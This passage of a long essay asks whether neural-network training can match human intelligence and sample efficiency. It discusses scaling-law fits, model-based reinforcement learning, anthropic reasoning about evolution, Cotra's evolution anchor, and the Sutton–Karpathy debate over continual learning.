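Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula failed where data were scarcest. They excluded five runs from their main fit because the losses were unusually high, and each of these runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. If this pattern continued, a brain-sized network trained in the usual way on as much language as a child receives would do even worse than the formula predicts.

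Newer work has found other faults. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula's predictions get worse the further researchers extend it to larger amounts of computation. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found its largest errors where model size and data were most out of balance. The original formula treats the effects of size and data as independent, but in their measurements, increasing both together lowered the loss more than the separate effects would suggest. Their replacement is

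*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*)^*k*

with *k* between 0.31 and 0.45 in their main experiments. The derivation still works, because keeping the loss constant only requires keeping the sum in brackets constant, so *k* drops out. Their fitted exponents give savings of between 2.6-fold and 8.6-fold. Patel's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the original formula being exactly right, although these fits also come from models far smaller than a brain.

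A deeper problem is that the formula predicts how well a model guesses the next token, and people are bad at that. Gwern says that even GPT-2 seems to do it better. If people can be more capable than a model while predicting text less accurately, we can't use a formula for prediction error to estimate how much data a brain-sized network would need to reach human ability.

### Large networks trained on little text

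Gwern proposes that size matters more than the formula suggests because engineers train large networks in the wrong way. In ordinary training, a network quickly settles on a solution that relies on memorising many details and superficial patterns. A much larger network, trained on a small but varied set of examples, might instead learn the underlying rules. Gwern would encourage this by repeatedly raising the learning rate (the size of each weight change) to a high level and lowering it again. The large changes would knock the network out of solutions based on memorising, a process Gwern calls "catapulting".

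Such a network would perform badly for much of its training and forget most of what it saw. Gwern thinks this resembles childhood, with its odd mistakes, sudden advances and lost early memories. He calls his own proposal "unlikely".

A full test would require training a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, perhaps 100 trillion, on about 100 million words. Gwern also suggests a smaller test using arithmetic. Researchers would compare training schedules by testing the networks on only the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems, where memorised tricks fail. The proposal would gain support if some schedule made errors on those problems fall faster as training increased, even if the network was worse on easy ones.

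In the nearest experiment so far, *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on computation. By coincidence, that is about as much language as Patel thinks a person gets. With standard methods, larger models eventually got worse. One with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it had fitted the training text too closely.

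The problem went away when the researchers regularised the models much more heavily. The largest models worked best with about 30 times the usual weight decay, and loss then kept falling as model size increased. Kim and colleagues extended this trend to unlimited parameters and estimated that the standard method would need 2.29 times as much data to do as well. When they averaged the predictions of many separately trained models, the estimate rose to 5.17 times. The best measured results were 2.09 times for one model and 3.75 times for a group of five.

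Gwern calls this work consistent with the proposal, and it shows that ordinary settings waste some of the advantage of size. But Kim and colleagues relied on weight decay and did not use repeated bursts of high learning rates. Their largest single model had seven parameters per token, while a brain has about 500,000 synapses for each word a person hears or reads. As they added data, the loss fell at nearly the same rate with all their methods, so the methods seem to reduce the data needed by a fixed factor. Gwern's idea requires a faster rate of improvement on hard problems, which the experiment didn't measure.

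### Learning from imagined experience

People can also think through the results of an action without taking it. Programs can do a version of this with model-based reinforcement learning. The program learns a model that predicts the results of its actions, then uses those predictions to plan or practise. Each real experience can then contribute to many imagined ones.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues built EfficientZero V2, one of the most sample-efficient programs of this kind. It uses its learned model to search among possible actions, and it revisits old experiences as the model improves. They tested it on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its median score was 1.29. It beat the human score on 15 games but failed badly on some of the others. In *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and the player has to explore,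 it scored 100 points, while the human scored about 70,000.

A later program, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It practised entirely inside its own model of the game and did better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data. These results show that known methods can learn some tasks from roughly human amounts of experience, even when they start with random weights. They fail mostly in games where a person would already have a good idea of what to try.

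In an online debate in 2026, one side used such results to argue that most of the sample-efficiency gap disappears when examined closely. On this view, the most dramatic comparisons are between an educated person and an untrained network, or between a human brain and a model small enough to run in a car. Companies have also had little reason to save data while text was plentiful. Model-based learning, larger networks and artificial training data could close much of the remaining gap, usually by using more computation for each real example.

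Byrnes doubted that prior experience is enough to explain the difference. He agreed that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all the training a self-driving car needs, because the teenager has a lifetime of other experience. But he argued that, if this experience explains the difference, engineers should be able to give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving, and get a good driver. No known program can do this, and he thinks companies would have used such an easy method if it existed.

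The main reply was that the resulting network would be too big for a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is about 1/3,000 of the number of synapses in the brain. That limit may explain why nobody sells such a car, but not why nobody has demonstrated the method in a data centre. The cost of the experiment might explain that.

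Byrnes also objects to leaving imagined practice out of the count of training data. If AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, had instead learned the rules from 100 real games and then simulated another 40 million, he would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. He thinks that in people, replaying memories takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it, because a person replaying a memory pays little attention to the outside world. When asked whether the brain might run many fast simulations unconsciously, he said he didn't find that plausible.

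Whether imagined practice should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer who is short of real data can ignore it. It matters for deciding whether the brain has a better algorithm, because a program that needs millions of imagined games to use what it learned in 100 real ones still gets less from each step than a person who needs neither. Byrnes admits that the opposing view, that brains learn quickly because they are like enormous language models, is coherent. He rejects it partly because brains keep learning throughout life and cortical circuits look nothing like transformer layers.

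### Separating the algorithm from the priors

An experiment that could decide between the explanations would give people and programs the same prior knowledge and then measure how much new data each needs. Dubey's hidden-cue games are a good starting point, but the players knew things that the program did not. Researchers could reduce that difference as follows:

1. Design a large set of games with meaningless pictures and scrambled controls, each following one rule from a fixed list.
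2. Teach people the list. Train the programs on practice games until they too respond to a new game by considering only the rules on the list.
3. Give both a new game and count the real and imagined actions each program needs, along with the real actions each person needs.
4. Compare the results with the smallest number that could be enough. If there are 1,024 equally likely rules and each observation can rule out half of those remaining, ten observations will identify the right one.

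If giving the programs the same list removed most of people's lead, priors would explain the gap. The brain would have a better way of learning from evidence if people still needed about ten observations and the programs needed thousands. Running the same games with several programs, including some that plan with a learned model and some that learn from their prompts, would show which kinds of algorithm fall short.

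Adults would still bring a lifetime of practice at studying lists and solving puzzles, which newborn animals lack. Researchers have raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with that of transformers. In a stricter version, they could record everything a chick sees from hatching and train a network on the same images in the same order. They could use an outer loop to evolve the network's starting state, limited to what a genome could hold, and ordinary backpropagation to train it. If the network learned as quickly as the chick, better priors would be enough to explain the chick's sample efficiency. If no starting state within that limit came close, but a different learning rule did, that would be strong evidence that the chick's brain uses a better learning algorithm than backpropagation.

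## Whether training can reproduce general intelligence

Brains may learn more from each example than trained networks do, but engineers could still reach general intelligence by a less efficient route. One reason to expect this is that evolution got there without understanding anything. The argument goes like this:

1. Natural selection, a search without understanding, produced general intelligence.
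2. Training a neural network is a similar search, and a much faster one.
3. Therefore training can produce general intelligence too.

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec defended arguments of this kind well before modern chatbots. Moravec drew an analogy with flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly before people built machines that did. Nobody in the debate doubts that natural selection produced human minds, but the conclusion follows only if natural selection succeeded without extraordinary luck and training resembles it in whatever made it succeed.

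### Whether evolution was lucky

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two possibilities. Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, because workable designs are common and small improvements lead to them, or it might evolve on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, anyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so our own existence seems to be no evidence about the odds.

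Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this position. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1 per cent are, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities that contain more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and learning it then makes the two equally likely.

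The self-indication assumption strongly supports the argument from evolution. If intelligence evolves easily, vastly more planets contain someone like us, so the assumption multiplies the odds that it does by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which no realistic evidence could outweigh. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will object to settling a question about biology with almost no biology. The assumption also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if you started out giving that any chance.

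Someone who accepts only the self-sampling assumption needs evidence that observers were not bound to find. Every intelligent species will find that its own ancestors evolved nervous systems, but not necessarily that other branches of life became clever independently, as they did on Earth. Octopuses use tools, and their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago.

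This is good evidence that getting from simple nervous systems to clever animals did not require extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about the steps before and after that. The wormlike ancestor may already have had some rare feature that made later intelligence possible, and octopus brains may work in a way that could never evolve to support human-level intelligence. No other species has reached the human level, although humans may have prevented that by getting there first.

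The timing of evolution provides another clue, which the economist Robin Hanson explained with locks. If people have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, those who succeed will have spent about the same time on each very hard lock, however hard it was, because anyone who took longer ran out of time. They also tend to have about that much time left at the end.

The same reasoning limits how many very improbable steps evolution needed. The chance of completing *n* such steps within time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce people and should stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion, so people appeared about 80 per cent of the way through that habitable period. Among planets where evolution succeeds, the proportion that succeed this early is 0.8ⁿ, which is 51 per cent for three hard steps, 21 per cent for seven and about one in five billion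 for a hundred. Under this model, it is also very likely that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But a single step can make intelligence extremely rare, and we can't tell from the timing how hard any one step was.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument without destroying it. The success of neural-network training has since provided better evidence. It isn't subject to the same selection effect, because people would have been around to ask the question even if neural networks had never got beyond labelling photographs. But it still depends partly on luck in evolution, because language models learned from text that evolved minds had written.

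### The cost of running evolution again

If natural selection did not produce general intelligence by luck, engineers could in principle produce it by simulating evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶, and they calculated that another century of growth at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could avoid some of evolution's waste, such as repeating mutations that have always been lethal, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation required by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

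Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a better-known estimate as part of a forecast of when "transformative AI" would arrive:

1. The earliest nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. The average ancestor over that time was probably something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 operations a second.
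3. About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment, which makes 10²⁵ operations a second.
4. Multiplying by 10¹⁶ seconds gives 10⁴¹ operations in all.

Cotra had spent less time on this estimate than on her others and doubted that it was the best guide. She also calculated how much computation a brain does in one human lifetime. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations in total. She guessed that if this was the right comparison, engineers would need about 1,000 times as many.

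The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a leading model of 2026.

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 (Cotra) | 10²⁴ |
| Middle estimate if a lifetime is the right guide (Cotra) | 10²⁷ |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
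| A leading model of 2026 (*Model size scaling in 2023 2031*) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| All animal brains since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |

Training Grok 4 used about one part in 200 trillion of the evolutionary total of 10⁴¹ operations. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a training run would reach the evolutionary total in about 20 years, though limits on money and electricity could easily prevent it.

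Later estimates were not very different. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* used animals' energy consumption to estimate upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰. The forum discussion *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* objects that these figures leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. One reply is that simple games might be enough if played for an enormously long time.

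Engineers produced fluent language and mathematical proofs through gradient descent, mostly on human text, using a tiny fraction of the computation estimated for rerunning evolution. That estimate was therefore a very loose upper limit on the computation needed for those abilities. Leading training runs now use about as much computation as Cotra suggested for the lifetime comparison, which she had considered unlikely to be right.

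Cotra's overall forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late to most forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her main mistake was expecting better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was about 200 per cent. That mistake had little to do with evolution.

### Byrnes's three ingredients

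Training could be powerful enough to produce general intelligence and still work very differently from evolution. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes says the analogy has three ingredients:

- Engineers run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, which searches automatically for an inner algorithm, the trained model.
- The search does most of the design work, so the engineers don't understand how the inner algorithm learns or plans.
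- The inner algorithm is generally intelligent by itself and no longer needs the search. A person who hears a hard question doesn't have to breed for several generations before answering.

Evolution had all three, but Byrnes expects AI to lack at least one. People might design the learning algorithm themselves and leave only a few settings to an automated search. Or the outer algorithm might have to keep running because the system needs to change its weights while it works. Byrnes thinks human learning works this way, with the inborn learning algorithm as the outer one and a person's knowledge and habits as the inner one.

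One of his reasons is the history of engineering. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they did not develop aircraft through a process like evolution. He also argues that if each candidate learner needs months to build an understanding of the world from nothing, a search can't test enough candidates to design a good one. Programmers would get impatient and start examining the failures themselves.

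A search could avoid this delay by finding an inner algorithm that already has plenty of knowledge and can add to it, but Byrnes thinks training for knowledge would undermine training for learning. If a model already knows what is in a biology textbook, it gains nothing from being able to learn from the textbook. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is too small to store the textbook's contents. Engineers would also be solving the same problem twice, since both the outer and the inner algorithm would have to be good at building knowledge.

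Byrnes's last objection is that a trained network may do some computations slowly. For example, it might learn to sort a list using matrix multiplications, which would be far slower than an ordinary sorting program. An engineer who understood what the network was doing could replace the sorting part, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a large trained model.

Language models fit the analogy better than these arguments suggest. Gradient descent produces the model, including ways to learn from a prompt that were not designed by anyone, and companies then usually run it with fixed weights. The conflict between knowing and learning also turned out to be mild, probably because every long text contains information the model couldn't have learned in training. Predicting the last chapter of a new novel, for example, is easier with both general knowledge about people and facts about the characters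 from earlier chapters. A model can also sort a list by writing and running an ordinary program.

The search did some of the design work, but people invented the transformer and chose the data. Byrnes called this kind of system, which starts with knowledge and extends it, the weakest point of his case, and he agreed that GPT-3 had at least part of what such a system requires. His prediction, which is still open, was that if a later GPT became generally intelligent, it would do so by continuing to update its weights while in use.

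### What evolution throws away

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out another difference. Nearly everything an animal learns in its lifetime disappears when it dies. Only its genes reach the next generation, and selection changes those slightly. In a training run, by contrast, each update to the weights builds on all the earlier ones.

Pope roughly estimates the size of this loss. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, a person goes through about 1.2 billion updates for each step that evolution takes. Humans avoid part of the loss by passing on knowledge through culture. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives this way, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

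The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did. Pope replies that humans advanced suddenly because culture removed an enormous waste, and training has no comparable waste to remove. The figures are guesses, and they are based on the assumption that an update to a brain is as useful as a step of evolution, but the difference is so large that the argument would hold even if the figures were considerably wrong.

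The loss of animals' learning when they die weakens the analogy between evolution and training, but it also supports the argument from evolution. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ operations for evolution includes all of that lost learning. Training keeps its results, so it should need much less computation and could succeed at a scale where a simulated evolution would fail.

But after training ends, a model with fixed weights normally loses what it works out during a session. This is a milder version of the problem that animals had before culture.

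### Sutton, Karpathy and "crappy evolution"

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, criticises language models mainly for this loss. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that AI researchers keep trying to build their own expertise into programs, which are then outperformed by simpler methods that can use more computing power. Nielsen quotes its main claim, that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton had two such methods in mind, search and learning.

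Many engineers thought the success of language models confirmed Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", but in 2025 Sutton disagreed. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) summarises his argument that people influence these models at every stage by choosing the text, the fine-tuning examples and the rewards. Sutton wants a system that learns as an animal does, by acting and seeing what happens, and that keeps learning for as long as it runs.

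Karpathy agreed that language models have no single clean algorithm that engineers could release into the world, but he denied that animals have one either. Speaking to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy*, he gave the example of a newborn zebra that runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned by trial and error. Engineers can't rerun the evolution that prepared the zebra, but they can train networks on the internet. In a written reply that MarketNews reposted, Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work. He describes the resulting models as ghosts rather than animals because they come from imitating what people wrote.

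Patel objected that evolution provides a way of acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining provides both. A network that predicts text memorises facts, but it also develops general methods for finding and continuing patterns. He suspects the facts hinder the network, and would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls a "cognitive core". Nobody has yet shown how cleanly the facts can be separated from this core.

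By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls language models a breakthrough but says that fluent language is perhaps "a quarter of intelligence". He now considers them an example of the bitter lesson, because they improved enormously with more computation, but also a warning from it, because he expects their dependence on human text to hold them back. He thinks artificial training data won't solve this, because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one and people still have to decide which data is useful. Karpathy has kept to his position too. According to the notes in *Animals vs Ghosts*, he repeated the comparison in a 2026 talk at Sequoia.

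Models have recently found mathematical proofs that no human had written, which counts against the idea that human text sets a firm limit. Sutton's partial answer is that a program doing mathematics already knows the rules and can have a computer check each step. An agent in the physical world isn't given such rules and has to learn how the world works. He says that AI has no examples of programs that learn a model of their surroundings and then plan with it, though he allows that there may be an exception. EfficientZero V2 is one exception, since it learns a model of each Atari game and searches it for good actions. Javed's narrower complaint is that programs don't plan with abstract ideas they discovered for themselves, and success at Atari doesn't settle whether he is right.

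### Learning after deployment

Sutton's most concrete criticism is that a language model's weights never change while people are using it, which is still true of most models. Sequoia Capital's interview mentions two exceptions, both from the coding company Cursor. As Javed understands it, Cursor gathers data from large numbers of users and then updates its models' weights in one go. This lets a model improve after release, but it is a poor way for one person to teach the model something, because that person's data is mixed with everyone else's.

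Updating a separate copy for each user runs into catastrophic forgetting. A network stores many skills in the same weights, so a change big enough to teach it one new thing can damage others. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" and proposes two remedies:

- Each weight gets its own step size, which the system learns. Most weights would then barely move in response to a new example, which would protect what they already store.
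- The system regularly adds a few new units with random weights, and backpropagation finds out which of them are useful. Ordinary training has this kind of random variety only at the start and gradually uses it up. Sutton's group published a version of this method, called continual backprop, in *Nature*.

Javed says engineers couldn't simply apply these methods to an existing language model, because the system has to learn how to learn from the start of training. Oak Lab hoped to produce much better continual learning within a couple of years, but a solution for large models is still only planned.

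A model can learn a good deal without changing its weights. In Patel's comparison, one version of Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of weights per token of training text but uses 320 kilobytes of working memory per token of its prompt, about 35 million times as much. The comparison measures storage rather than understanding, but it fits Karpathy's description of trained knowledge as a "hazy recollection" and of the prompt as working memory. A model usually answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its prompt.

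Assistants can also save notes and read them later, which works well for facts such as a user's preferences. It is less clear that notes can replace practice. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Over two or three years, some learn to walk again by watching their feet. Written instructions alone would hardly have been enough, because these people had to rebuild a skill that everything else depended on.

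### Matching human performance

The argument from evolution combines three claims that need different evidence: that training can match what people can do, that it can match how people learn, and that it must copy the brain to do either.

The evidence that trained models can match human performance is strongest in mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models can't have memorised the solutions. By late 2026, trained models had also settled famous open problems.

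Models are less dependable on questions that people find easy, especially when they have to be right every time. If a model had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right on each try, it would get five in a row right only 86 per cent of the time.

Such slips matter more in a job with hundreds of steps. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported testing six models on tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although they included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two top scorers on its general capabilities index. One employer's tasks can't represent all work, but they are a useful check on the idea that success in mathematics carries over to everything else.

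None of the three views of the brain predicted this pattern. In 2020 Hasson and colleagues expected direct fit to handle perception and everyday language, but thought deliberate reasoning was beyond the networks of the time. Models have since proved new theorems. Defenders of direct fit could reply that these models were trained on a huge amount of mathematics, so their training examples are dense even there. That would explain success on familiar kinds of problems better than it would explain new proofs.

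Zador's forecast that language and reasoning would need a more brain-like design was also wrong. Byrnes doubted that the GPT approach would lead to general intelligence, which he said should include the ability to develop new concepts for problems nobody had thought about before. The mathematical results show that trained models can do at least some of this.

### Matching human learning

Trained models are much further from matching how people learn. People need far less data to learn a language, and a new employee usually becomes more useful over months of ordinary work. Models learn quickly from a prompt, but lasting changes to their weights still take many examples and usually a separate round of training.

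Hasson and colleagues argued that children's experience is dense enough for direct fit to work, which makes it hard to explain why language models need thousands of times as many words as children do. They would probably have to give a larger role to inherited constraints on learning, or to what children see and do. Zador's view implied that a network without an evolutionary history would need far more data, and this has held up well. The lack of continual learning fits Byrnes's view best, since he expected an intelligent system would have to keep updating itself as it worked.

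Current models don't learn like people, but that is not evidence that training can't produce systems that do. Sutton's proposed solution is a way of training neural networks, and automated searches have found learning rules that beat human-designed ones on games. Companies have also had commercial reasons to keep the weights fixed, since one model that serves everyone is easier to test than millions of copies that change every day.

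### Whether a machine has to copy the brain

Engineers evidently don't have to copy the brain closely to achieve many kinds of performance. Karpathy speculates that a transformer resembles a piece of cortex because it can learn patterns in almost any kind of data. But nobody gave language models a cortex's wiring, a hypothalamus or a newborn's reflexes. Zador's claim that only a brain-like machine can match people could still be true of abilities that models lack, such as an animal's agility.

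It is harder to say what human-like learning would require. Byrnes expects engineers to arrive at something like the cortex's learning algorithm, because he thinks it relies on principles that work well for any learner. He sees no need to copy the rewards that make people fear spiders. On the direct-fit view, engineers would need dense experience and a suitable objective more than any detail of the brain. Sutton calls animal learning "a source of inspiration but not constraint".

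A single machine that learned as efficiently as a person by a quite different method would refute the claim that a machine must copy the brain to learn that efficiently. An equally efficient brain-like machine would show that copying works, but it would not confirm the claim, because other methods might work just as well.
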